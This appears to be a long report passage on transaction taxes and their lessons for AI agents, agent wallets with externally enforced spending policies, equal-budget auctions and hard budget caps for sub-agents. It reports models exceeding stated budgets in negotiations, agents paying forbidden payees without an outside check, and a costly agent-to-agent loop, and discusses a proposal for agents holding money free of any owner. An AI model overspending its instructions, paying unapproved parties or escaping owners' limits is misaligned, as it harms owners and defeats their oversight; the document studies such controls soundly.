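In the same month, Italy's exchange began charging members that sent more than 100 orders per completed trade. The charge was 1 to 2.5 euro cents per excess order, up to €1,000 a day per firm. A firm that had reached the maximum could send further orders free. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2014) found that depth collapsed in the most heavily traded shares and that trades moved prices more, while spreads stayed the same. Comparable shares elsewhere in Europe showed no such change.

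In *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, Capelle-Blancard (2015) followed 100 Italian and 120 German stocks for three years and found that the tax had no lasting effect on spreads or trading in the largest companies' shares. Trading did fall when he narrowed the window to four months, so the early reaction may have worn off. He didn't measure order book depth. His result for spreads is compatible with Friederich and Payne's, since a buyer of ten shares may pay the same price as before even if there are too few offers at that price to fill an order for ten thousand.

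In March 2013 Italy added two taxes. The main one was 0.12 percent on purchases of shares in companies worth over €500 million, or 0.22 percent if the buyer bought privately rather than on an exchange. It applied to each day's net purchases, so a program's trades were untaxed if it bought shares in the morning and sold them by evening. The second tax was aimed at such programs. According to Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe*, it was 0.02 percent on orders changed or cancelled within half a second, and applied once changes and cancellations passed a 60 percent threshold in a given share. Market makers were exempt.

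The two taxes started together, so their effects are very hard to separate, and Capelle-Blancard's estimates cover both. Spreads on the largest companies' shares narrowed by about 1.5 cents per €100, and volatility fell. But when he compared taxed mid-sized companies with smaller Italian ones instead of German ones, spreads appeared to widen. He concludes that the taxes had no meaningful effect on spreads or volatility, which is reasonable given that the direction of the change in spreads depends on the comparison group.

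Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, tried to isolate the effect of the fast-cancellation levy. Trading on the Milan exchange had not fallen, so she inferred that trades arriving from the private market had hidden a decline of 42.5 percent, and she assumed that fast traders accounted for 40 percent of volume. This gave an elasticity of −135, meaning that a 1 percent rise in trading costs would cut fast trading by 135 percent. She put trading costs at 3 percent of a share's value, so the levy raised them by only 0.67 percent, but even that implied a 90 percent fall in fast trading. A later abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against a financial transactions tax* (2015), lowers the elasticity to about −9, a fifteenfold change that makes the estimate too unstable for a regulator to use in setting a rate.

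The higher rate on private deals had a much clearer effect. It was a tenth of a percentage point higher than the rate on exchanges, which was enough to make many buyers change how they traded. In Coelho's data, private trading in Italian shares fell by 85 percent relative to Spanish shares. Capelle-Blancard found that total trading in Italian shares fell from around €1,000 billion in the year before the tax to €800 billion in the year after. Private deals accounted for the whole decline, while trading on exchanges rose.

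### France's tax on share purchases

France started taxing purchases of shares in its largest companies in August 2012, at 0.2 percent. It exempted market makers and taxed only net purchases at the end of the day, so high-frequency traders were effectively exempt. They still reduced their trading by 35 percent, more than any other group, according to *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017). High-frequency traders earn money by trading with slower investors, who traded less after the tax. Wider spreads also made high-frequency traders' orders for immediate execution less profitable.

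Total trading volume in the taxed shares fell by about 10 percent relative to comparable untaxed shares. The most actively traded shares, where the exchange pays fast traders to supply offers, were hardly affected. In the other taxed shares, volume fell by 20 percent and trading conditions worsened significantly. Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign of the benefits that supporters of such taxes expect, namely less pointless trading and more stable prices, though frequent traders did sell French shares to investors who hold them for longer. The tax raised €198 million in its first five months, a pace of about €475 million a year, compared with an initial projection of €1.1 billion.

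A separate French tax of 0.01 percent on cancelled orders applied only to high-frequency trading carried out in France. Veryzhenko, Harb and colleagues (2017) report in *The Impact of the French Financial Transaction Tax on HFT Activities* that the government estimated this tax raised nothing in 2012.

Later work suggests that the fall in volume was smaller or shorter. Coelho measured a drop of 24 percent in the first month, and Colliard and Hoffmann's 10 percent covers a longer period. In *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) found that investors had brought trades forward to avoid the starting date, which exaggerates the fall after it. Allowing for this, they found only weak evidence of a lasting reduction in trading, and weak evidence that volatility fell. A review by the French market regulator, AMF (2017), puts the initial fall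 at 10 to 20 percent and notes that trading in French shares grew by nearly 30 percent in 2015. Trading might have grown faster without the tax, so this growth doesn't show that the tax was harmless.

The French tax had little lasting effect on spreads or volatility in the market as a whole. ECB (2013), an analysis by the European Central Bank, attributes this to the exemption for market makers. The contrast with Canada supports this explanation. Market makers there had to pay a fee of about a cent per trade, and spreads widened by 9 percent. France charged ordinary buyers 20 cents per $100 but exempted market makers, and spreads in its most liquid shares barely moved. Who pays seems to matter more than the rate, though the two studies differ too much in design for a precise comparison.

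France's increase in its rate from 0.3 to 0.4 percent in April 2025 had a similar result. Trading in taxed shares fell while trading in smaller, untaxed French companies grew, and spreads and volatility stayed in line with other countries, according to AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025). AMAFI's volume figures deserve some caution, because it is an association of French financial firms that argues against the tax, and the increase came within days of the American tariff announcements that shook stock markets worldwide.

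### When another market stays untaxed

Sweden's tax is the standard example of a transaction tax driving trading abroad. Sweden introduced it in 1984 at 1 percent for a purchase and sale combined, then doubled it in 1986. People still did most of the trading at the time. According to Coelho's summary of a 1993 study by the economist Steven Umlauf, trading on the Stockholm exchange fell by 60 percent and trading in the affected companies' shares moved to London. Umlauf found no reduction in volatility. The exchanges' trade body, quoted in Finadium's *WFE*, says trading returned after Sweden repealed the tax, though its members have an obvious interest in the matter.

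According to Capelle-Blancard, the Swedish tax was so easy to avoid because it depended on who was trading, applying to residents who bought Swedish shares. The French and Italian taxes on purchases depend on where the company that issued the share has its registered office, so buyers can't avoid them by trading from abroad. Coelho found little sign of trade leaving either country. Investors had easier ways to avoid the tax, such as contracts that pay out the change in a share's price without anyone buying the share. Italy began taxing these contracts in September 2013, but France did not tax them.

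Agent-based models can show what happens in the market that traders move to when another is taxed, which the Swedish data cannot. In *The effectiveness of Keynes–Tobin transaction taxes when heterogeneous agents can trade in different markets* (2006), Frank Westerhoff and Roberto Dieci simulate two markets whose traders either follow price trends or bet on a return to fundamental value. Traders move towards whatever strategy and market has recently been profitable, so a tax in one market drives speculators into the other. Prices become steadier in the taxed market and more erratic in the other. A government that measured only its own market would therefore judge the tax a success and miss the instability it caused elsewhere. A uniform tax in both markets steadies prices in both.

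The effect of a tax depends on how the simulated market matches buyers and sellers. In *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures* (2009), Pellizzari and Westerhoff found that a tax can reduce volatility where specialist dealers always supply enough offers. Where traders rely on one another's offers, a tax is unlikely to steady prices, because it leaves fewer offers and each remaining order moves the price further. This fits the evidence from real markets, where market makers exempt from the tax kept the French market steady and thinly traded shares suffered most.

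### Which results carry over to AI agents

Trading programs compete on speed to buy and sell a product that is identical everywhere, while the Rotterdam consultant's agent negotiates over a freight report that nobody else sells in quite the same form. The Canadian result depends heavily on this difference. A market maker needs thousands of messages to update its standing offer because anyone can accept it at any moment, including just after the news has changed. The consultant's agent quotes a price when somebody asks, so a message fee wouldn't force it to widen its margin for that reason. Agents that post prices for uniform goods, such as an hour of computing time, could be in the same position as the market maker.

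The size of the French and Canadian responses also depended on traders' thin margins. A firm that earns a cent or two per trade has to react to a charge of one cent. The consultant's agent makes $22 on a $40 report, and the original French rate would take 8 cents of that. The 35 percent fall in fast trading therefore does not predict how agents that sell whole pieces of work would respond. It may be a better guide for agents that earn their money from many very cheap exchanges, which are the ones a micro-tax is meant to restrain.

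Taxing only the day's net purchases protected intermediaries in France because a share bought in the morning cancels out one sold in the afternoon. An agent that buys data and sells a report ends the day with two taxable exchanges that don't cancel. Agents that act as intermediaries would need an explicit exemption to get the same protection, and somebody would have to decide which agents qualify.

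The Italian move away from private deals depended much less on speed or uniform products. Buyers only had to notice that one route cost less than another, and AI agents that see the tax in the price could do the same. Sweden's experience may be more relevant to agents than the French and Italian success in keeping trading from moving abroad. A French share remains French wherever it is traded, and an official record shows who owns it. A freight report has no such record, so a tax on it has to depend on where the owner, customer or platform is located. Two agents might be able to avoid that tax by making the same deal on another platform.

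## Wallets for individual agents

Two agents can move a deal to another platform, but the payment still has to come from an account. A rule attached to that account applies wherever the deal takes place, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. An agent with its own wallet still chooses what to buy and from whom, but software outside its control approves or blocks the payment.

### From request to record

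Fireblocks, a company that holds digital money for other firms, describes an agent's payment from start to finish. First, the owner moves a small sum into an account reserved for one agent. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar).

The agent then asks a seller's website for some data, and the site replies with a price. Many agent wallets handle this exchange through x402, a protocol named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". The designers of the web reserved that code for small payments, which never caught on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, attributes the failure to the effort of deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. An owner who writes a spending policy for an agent makes that decision once instead of for every page.

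The agent accepts the price by asking Fireblocks to sign a payment. Fireblocks' software checks the request against the owner's policy and signs only if the policy allows it. Signing requires a private key, a secret number that gives anyone who has it full control of the money, so the agent never receives the key. Circle, which issues USDC, splits the key for its agent wallets into two shares that are both needed to sign, and doesn't show either share to the agent.

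The payment leaves two records, one on the blockchain and one with the firm that settles payments for the seller. The owner can compare them without relying on the agent's report of what it bought.

### A wallet with ten dollars in it

Suppose the Rotterdam consultant sets up a second agent to look up shipping schedules and puts $10 in its wallet. The policy allows up to $2 per payment and $5 per day, and only three payees: a port register, a tide service and a translation agent. On the first day the agent makes seven requests.

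| Payee | Amount | Result | Spent that day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port register | $1.50 | Paid | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| Port register | $2.50 | Refused, over $2 | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| Weather archive | $1.00 | Refused, not an allowed payee | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| Translation agent | $2.00 | Paid | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| Tide service | $1.80 | Refused, would bring the day to $5.30 | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| Tide service | $1.50 | Paid | $5.00 | $5.00 |
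| Port register | $0.10 | Refused, daily limit reached | $5.00 | $5.00 |

On the second day the agent spends the other $5. On the third day, a 50-cent request to the port register is within the rules but fails because the wallet is empty. The consultant can lose at most $5 in a day and $10 before the next top-up.

The daily limit must be programmed carefully. After the payment to the translation agent, $1.50 of the day's allowance is left. If the agent sends two requests for $1.50 at the same moment, and the software checks each one against the $1.50, both pass and the day's total reaches $6.50. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agent wallets that prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step. The software also reads the payee and amount from the payment it is about to sign, so an agent can't get a $100 payment approved by describing it as $1.

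Wang's protocol runs eight checks, including the three in the example. The other five cover the time of day, the blockchain, the type of transaction, the balance that must remain, and whether this is the agent's first payment, which the owner may want to review. Limits apply to each currency separately, so an agent with limits of $5 and €5 can spend both.

An agent can also have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. If the consultant adds a policy that allows payments of up to $4 to the port register, the $2.50 request passes, even though the older policy forbids it. To reduce the risk of an unwise change, Wang requires a fingerprint or face scan before a limit goes up. Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any policy change.

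### Why the limit has to be outside the agent

The program that Fireblocks supplies for agents "enforces no spending limit of its own", according to its documentation. It can check that the balance covers the price, but this only prevents payments that would fail anyway. Unless a policy rule forbids it, the account pays whatever the seller asks, up to its balance. If an owner deposits $1,000 and writes no rules, the agent can spend all of it, which the owner probably did not intend.

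Telling an agent its budget is not an adequate substitute for a wallet with a payment limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's instructions stated a budget and told it to reject any deal above that figure. The models usually kept to the budget, but each of them sometimes agreed to pay more. The rate of overspending ranged from 0.4 percent for GPT-4o mini to 12 percent for the small model Qwen2.5 7B, and was between 2 and 3 percent for OpenAI's much stronger o3 and o4-mini. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. A wallet with the budget as its payment limit would have refused all of those purchases.

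*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a check on simulated payment agents. The author's own company made the check, and the models could not see it. The agents paid a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it, while 25,370 payments still went through.

This protection works only if the agent has no other way to access the key. Wang states that the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can call the signing software directly, and requires the policies and spending totals to be stored where the agent can't change them. A wallet program that runs on the agent's computer and keeps its files in the agent's folder could have all eight checks and still fail this condition.

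### What the checks cost

Wang has not yet measured how much delay such controls add, but plans a test with 1,500 invented requests. The target is less than 200 milliseconds for a typical transaction.

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) measured response times on a test system that sells data to agents, with limits of $10 per request and $100 per day. An ordinary request took about 9 milliseconds when the data were free, 107 when the agent had to pay, and 87 when it had to pay and the limits applied. The last figure is lower because half the requests in that group exceeded the daily limit, and a refusal skips the slow work of settling a payment. The average therefore doesn't show how long the check takes, though Uddin and colleagues believe it adds very little. Even at 87 milliseconds per payment, an agent that makes one payment at a time could complete eleven in a second. But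 the APEX payments were simulated, and a real bank or blockchain would add its own delay.

Uddin and colleagues also report that the limits cut spending by 27 percent, from $550 to $400. This follows from the test's design. A script sent up to 20 requests of $10 per run, and the daily limit stopped each run after ten payments. The script couldn't respond by choosing cheaper data or making fewer purchases. Of the $150 saved, $100 came from the scenario meant to represent normal use, so most of the spending the limit blocked had not been identified as wasteful.

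The demand on the owner's attention may be a bigger problem than the delay. In Wang's protocol, a refused request goes to the owner's phone, where it waits for 30 minutes by default. Wang acknowledges that someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading, and the protocol doesn't yet guard against this. A tight limit that produces many requests could therefore protect the owner less than a looser one.

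### Four ways to hold the money

Agent wallets differ mainly in where the money waits and who refuses a bad payment.

| Form | Where the money waits | Who or what refuses a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | In an account that the owner has topped up | The wallet company, or an empty balance |
| Virtual card | In the owner's usual account | The card issuer |
| Programmable blockchain account | In the account itself | Code that the blockchain network runs |
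| Signed mandate | With the owner, or with a third party | Whoever verifies the signature |

The simplest agent wallet is a prepaid balance. *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026) describes an Indian version that opened in November under a central bank licence. The user adds money by card or bank transfer, sets a budget and rules, and links the wallet to an agent by confirming a phone number. The agent never receives the user's bank details and can so far pay only bills. Cashfree also has a checkout for agents, in which the customer approves the final payment.

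Several technology companies combine a prepaid balance with stablecoins. Circle lets the owner set daily or monthly limits and list allowed and forbidden addresses. It also screens every transfer against sanctions lists, one of the few checks in these products that protect outsiders rather than the owner. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers spending limits per transaction and per session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A session limit caps daily spending only if the number of sessions per day is also limited.

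Cloudflare announced its own wallets for agents in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* describes two kinds. The owner keeps money in an Account Wallet and uses it to fund the agents' Virtual Wallets, each of which has a spending cap, approved merchants and transaction limits. An agent that reaches its cap can ask for more.

A virtual card, such as one of Stripe's single-use card numbers, works at ordinary shops and doesn't require the owner to set money aside. It is poorly suited to small payments because of the processor's minimum fee. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) puts that fee at about 30 cents, three times the price of a 10-cent port record.

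A programmable blockchain account has the rules written into its code, and the network rejects any transaction that breaks them. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on the number of transactions, and a circuit breaker that suspends an agent whose spending suddenly speeds up. No company can waive these rules, but no company can reverse a mistaken payment either. Circle and its competitor Tether can, however, freeze their stablecoins, and have done so when authorities requested it. Fireblocks and Circle also settle payments on blockchains, but Fireblocks checks the owner's rules on its own systems, so its customers depend on the company as they would on a bank.

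A signed mandate can authorise exactly one purchase, whereas the other three forms authorise a range of possible purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, the shopper signs a mandate for either a particular basket of goods or instructions for a later purchase. Anyone can then check whether the agent bought what the shopper agreed to, which a spending limit doesn't make possible. In Wang's protocol, the buyer's and seller's agents both sign a related document, so that neither can alter the terms afterwards. The owner signs a certificate that states what the agent may do and how much it may spend, rather than signing each deal. The agent can then work while the owner is asleep, but in a dispute the certificate proves only that the purchase was within the agent's authority. The owner's signature on the actual basket is stronger evidence, but the owner has to be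 present to give it.

### What a separate account adds

When ten agents share one company card, the statement shows the total but not which agent bought what. Fireblocks recommends giving each agent its own account and credentials, and compares this to a set of corporate cards, each with its own limit and ledger. Cloudflare plans to give wallets readable addresses, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, so that shops can also see which organisation an agent works for. But according to Help Net Security, showing the address is optional, so owners who don't want to be identified can leave it out.

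Separate credentials also let the owner shut out one agent while the others keep working. In Wang's protocol, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, which cancels its pending requests and blocks new ones. The freeze doesn't recall payments the wallet has already signed or money a third party holds for a deal.

A wallet's balance limits the loss even if every policy rule is wrong. Fireblocks advises owners to deposit only a working budget and top it up on a schedule. But ten agents with $10 each tie up $100, even if they spend only $20 between them on a normal day. One agent may also run out in the middle of a job while the other nine have money to spare.

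Separate wallets would give a government a place to collect a tax. The wallet company knows the amount of every payment and could deduct 5 percent before passing it on, much as an employer withholds income tax. A tax could also apply when one of the consultant's two agents works for the other. No money moves between them if they share an account, but if each has its own wallet, the payment is visible.

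However, an owner can open several wallets for one agent, so separate wallets do not prove that there are separate agents. Opening extra wallets would undermine any exemption or allowance granted per wallet.

### Automation without autonomy

A wallet lets software pay without asking a person each time. Allen and colleagues call this automation, and they list as a misconception some companies' claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn and spend for itself. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A system may act on what it perceives and learns rather than on fixed rules, or it may keep running when someone tries to stop it. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the model more capable and the owner can still switch off the computer that runs it. Automated payments don't require a blockchain, since ordinary banks and card companies can offer them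 through their own software interfaces. The distinctive advantage of a blockchain is that no intermediary can easily block an agent's payments or treat them differently from a person's.

Xu proposes that agents own their wallets and assets without a human sponsor, buy their own computing time and electricity, and build a public record of their performance. Xu argues that people can't supervise millions of agents that make payments worth a fraction of a cent, and that an agent dependent on someone else's bank account will always be a tool. Because nobody can sue or imprison an agent, its reputation would serve as collateral, and it would lose future business if it cheated.

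With the wallets described above, the owner writes the rules and software applies them to every payment, so nobody has to supervise payments individually, which would indeed be impossible at that scale. Allen and colleagues also point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that an anonymous operator can start again under a new name. Under Xu's proposal, there would be no owner to set a limit, revoke a key or pay for the damage. Wang rejects the proposal for similar reasons, and wants agents to be able to trade without ever having final control of the money.

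### Equal budgets and an agent currency

An owner usually decides how much to put in an agent's wallet based on what the work requires and how much the owner can tolerate losing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a society could also use starting balances to make an agent economy fairer.

Their model is an auction devised by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Shipwreck survivors each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on an uninhabited island. The division is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. In the version for agents, every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and the users' agents, which are not themselves for sale, bid for shared resources such as computing power, private data or a place at the front of a queue.

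Suppose two owners have 100 credits each, and the auction offers ten hours of computing and ten hours of access to a database. The first owner mainly needs computing, so their agent bids 80 credits on it and 20 on the database. The second owner's agent does the reverse. The bids for each resource total 100, so every hour costs 10 credits. The first owner gets eight hours of computing and two of database access, the second gets two and eight, and neither would want to swap. When budgets are equal and everyone faces the same prices, owners will almost certainly not want to swap, because each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to. If the first owner had started with 150 credits and the second with 50, the second could not have afforded the first owner's bundle and might well have preferred it.

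The currency would have other uses too. If two agents are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same week, one could give way in exchange for credits and spend them later on something its owner cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues also hope that a separate currency would partly insulate the human economy from a crash among agents. Regulators would have to control the currency's exchange for ordinary money.

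That exchange is a weak point for the equal budgets as well. If anyone can buy credits for dollars, a rich owner can turn 100 credits into 10,000, and the budgets are no longer equal. If nobody can, agents can spend their credits only within the scheme. A compromise might let owners buy a limited number of credits each month, but somebody would have to enforce the limit and prevent private sales. The wallets now on the market instead tie agents closely to the human economy. Allen and colleagues find that payments through x402 and similar protocols are overwhelmingly in dollar stablecoins.

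Equal budgets can also reduce the total benefit, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. An owner with an urgent need receives the same number of credits as an owner with little need, and the auction has no way to measure how much more an extra hour would help the first. People without an agent, including those who don't want one, would get nothing from the auction. Tomašev and colleagues say that these people would need some additional arrangement but don't design one.

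### When one agent bargains better than another

Tomašev and colleagues object that equal budgets need not give owners equal chances, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or do more with what it wins. The envy test can miss this. Suppose the second owner's agent misunderstands its instructions and also bids 80 credits on computing and 20 on the database. Each owner now gets five hours of each. Their bundles are identical, so neither envies the other and the division passes the test, although both owners would have preferred the original division.

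Ability matters even more when agents negotiate. In Dworkin's auction everyone pays the same price, but in a market where each pair of agents haggles, a good negotiator pays less. Two owners with 100 credits each then can't afford the same things, so there is no longer a reason to expect that neither will envy the other. The available experiments all involve bargaining, so they are better evidence about such markets than about the auction.

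Zhu and colleagues matched the language model DeepSeek-R1 against itself and against three weaker models, and compared 39 deals that every pairing completed. As sellers, the weaker models received 7 to 14 percent less than DeepSeek-R1 did from the same buyer, and as buyers they paid only 1 to 2 percent more. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's loss as a share of profit would be larger. The worst result came from GPT-3.5, which was already more than two years old, and most owners today would face a smaller gap.

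A larger budget could be a disadvantage. Buyers in that study obtained discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budget level than at the tightest. Many revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. Part of the difference arises because a buyer that obeys a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. Still, an owner might do better to keep the real limit in the wallet's policy and give the agent a lower figure.

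Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to testing equal budgets with unequal agents. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and let agents buy and sell belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. It ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

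Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12 and the average about $20. Saving $2.45 on a $20 item is a 12 percent discount, so $100 spent through Opus bought roughly what $114 would have bought through Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle in a market where Opus was selling it and $38 in one where Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so owners could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough.

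The employees hardly noticed the price gaps, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people can't tell that they are losing, asking them whether they envy anyone won't reveal it. The participants were volunteers from one company. Goods were actually exchanged only for a market in which everyone had Opus, so the price gaps come from deals that agents agreed to but nobody carried out.

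Giving everyone an equally good agent would address the problem more directly than giving everyone an equal budget, but the quality of that agent would still matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations in simulated supply chains, some of them between stronger and weaker models of the same family. It finds that a model's capability governs how efficient and reliable the bargaining is. Restricting everyone to the same weak model would therefore probably remove the advantage of the rich but make deals worse overall.

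## Hard caps and how they are passed down to sub-agents

In 2025, two AI agents reportedly sent each other messages for eleven days before anyone noticed. GetOnStack, the company that ran them, put the cost at $47,000. One agent had asked the other for help, the other had asked for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens its case for hard caps with this story. The paper cites a news article, but the story originally came from a post by GetOnStack.

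According to the summary of that post in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), four agents researching market data cost $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth. These add up to $25,658, and the summary does not explain the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000. The loop does not explain the early growth either. If it ended with the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third, when the weekly bill had already risen sevenfold. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a digest by Data Party THU, repeats the main figures but relies on the same post, which also advertised GetOnStack's own platform for running agents.

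The total is therefore doubtful, but a cap would clearly have helped. With a limit of $500 a week, the agents would have stopped in the second week, and all four weeks could have cost at most $1,627.

These were charges for running the language model. A wallet's spending policy can refuse a purchase because the seller states the price beforehand, but nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until the model has finished its answer.

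### Stopping after the limit or reserving before the call

Providers charge for the tokens they receive and those the model generates. The simplest cap adds up the cost of finished calls and blocks further calls once the total reaches the limit. Suppose an agent with a $5 cap has spent $4.90, and its next call turns out to cost 60 cents. The call goes ahead because the total is still below $5, and the agent ends up spending $5.50. If ten agents share the cap and all start such a call at once, the total reaches $10.90.

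Going one call over a cap hardly matters when each call is cheap, but a single call can be expensive. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of agents that ran over budget, lists a case in which one call used up to 2 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million, 2 million tokens would cost $6 and break a $5 cap even if the agent had spent nothing before. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system can't stop a single expensive call, because it counts the cost only after the call ends.

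The alternative is to reserve the cost in advance. Before each call, the software works out the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the remaining budget, or refuses the call if the budget is too small. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and the next call could cost 60 cents, the software refuses it. If the agent has $1 left, the software sets aside 60 cents, the call costs 25 cents, and the agent has 75 cents for its next step. The method needs a maximum answer length, which the software sends with the request and the provider has to respect.

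Khan compared the two methods on a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents. Each of five existing tools exceeded the cap in all 30 of its runs, while a program that reserved the cost in advance never did. Two of the five add up money after each call. The other three count steps, which limits spending poorly because one step can cost far more than another. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, the bill reached almost 14 times the cap under a step counter.

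Such tiny caps make the tools that add up spending look worse than they would in practice. Under a $50 cap, the same extra call would exceed the limit by a small fraction of a percent. The task was also a fixed retry loop, so the agents had no real chance to spend less in response to the cap.

Agents can also run up a large bill without looping. According to ZenML, GetOnStack also described agents that loaded a whole set of documentation for every request. This increased the size of a request from 1,000 tokens to 45,000 and the daily cost from $30 to $1,350. A daily cap in dollars would have caught this, but a limit on the number of steps would not.

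### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When an agent hires others, its cap has to cover their spending too. The usual rule is called budget conservation: an agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands to its sub-agents may not exceed its own budget. For an agent A with budget B_A, own spending c_A and sub-agents with budgets B_1 to B_n,

c_A + B_1 + B_2 + … + B_n ≤ B_A

Suppose the Rotterdam consultant allows $5 in model calls for one freight report. The consultant's agent passes $2 to an agent that gathers data and $1.20 to one that draws charts. The data agent passes 80 cents of its $2 to an agent that searches port records.

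| Agent | Budget | Passed on | Left for its own calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's agent | $5.00 | $3.20 | $1.80 |
| Data agent | $2.00 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Port-records agent | $0.80 | none | $0.80 |
| Chart agent | $1.20 | none | $1.20 |

The last column adds up to $5, so the report can't cost more than that even if every agent malfunctions at once. If only the port-records agent gets stuck in a loop, it stops after spending its 80 cents. The data agent and everything below it can cost at most $1.20 plus 80 cents, which is the data agent's budget, and the same holds one level up. The software only has to compare each agent's budget with the budgets of the agents it hires directly, however long the chain gets.

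The software must subtract a delegated budget from the agent's own budget when the agent hands it over. If the $3.20 stayed in the consultant's agent's budget until the sub-agents had spent it, the agent might spend the full $5 itself, and the report could cost $8.20.

Fixed shares, like separate wallets, can leave one agent short while another has money to spare. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or by request, with a cap on each request. They would hold back 10 to 15 percent for surprises and return unspent money to a common pool. If the chart agent spends only 70 cents of its $1.20, the remaining 50 cents can go to the data agent.

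Sub-agents could instead draw on one shared budget, which leaves no money idle but allows the same race condition as two simultaneous payments from one wallet. If $1 is left and two sub-agents each attempt an 80-cent call, both may check the balance before either has paid, and together they spend $1.60.

The remedy, a lock, is also the same as in Wang's wallet protocol. It lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it, so the second finds only 20 cents left and has to wait or give up. Splitting the dollar into two 50-cent budgets is also safe, but then neither sub-agent can make its call.

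### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan build budget conservation into a broader agreement between an agent and whoever gives it work. A contract has seven parts, shown here with an invented example:

| Part | What it sets | Freight-report example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Input | A route and a range of dates |
| O | Output and its minimum quality | A two-page report |
| S | Skills and tools the agent may use | Web search, no payments |
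| R | Resource limits | 100,000 tokens, 10 searches, $5 |
| T | Starting time and duration | 30 minutes from activation |
| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | Rates complete (0.6), chart included (0.4) |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | A limit reached, cancellation, a fatal error |

A contract starts as drafted and becomes active once the resources are available. It can then end in four ways. It is fulfilled when the weights of the satisfied criteria add up to at least a set threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 requires both the rates and the chart, while at 0.6 the rates alone would be enough. The contract is violated if the agent reaches a resource limit, expires when time runs out, and is terminated if someone cancels it.

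Ye and Tan's definitions conflict when an agent uses exactly its budget. They allow consumption up to and including the budget, but also treat a contract as violated once consumption equals the budget. This is easy to fix, but a programmer has to decide whether using the whole budget counts as a violation.

The system applies the limits in two ways. It shows the agent its remaining budget in the prompt, which helps only if the agent takes notice. An outside monitor also counts consumption after every action and halts the agent at the limit, whatever the agent decides. Ye and Tan tested the system in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite:

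| Task | With a contract | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds at most, budget shown | No token limit, 6 rounds at most, budget not shown | 90% fewer tokens, 525 times lower variance |
| 50 research reports | Three agents share 100,000 tokens | No limits | No violations of budget conservation |
| 50 logic puzzles | Time limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning in the longer modes | The three modes with one another | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
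| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | No contract | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

In the programming experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it, then approved it or sent it back. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Variance fell 525-fold, which means the standard deviation fell by a factor of about 23. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about twice the average, so a few very long runs must have used a large share of the tokens.

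The token cap cannot have produced the saving, because no run reached it. The average run with a contract used 7 percent of its 50,000 tokens, and the reported variance is too small for any of the 70 runs to have used more than about 30,000. The agents either stopped earlier because of the three-round limit or wrote less because they could see their budget, and the experiment does not separate these effects. It is good evidence that combining limits with information reduces runaway token use, but it does not show how a token cap works alone.

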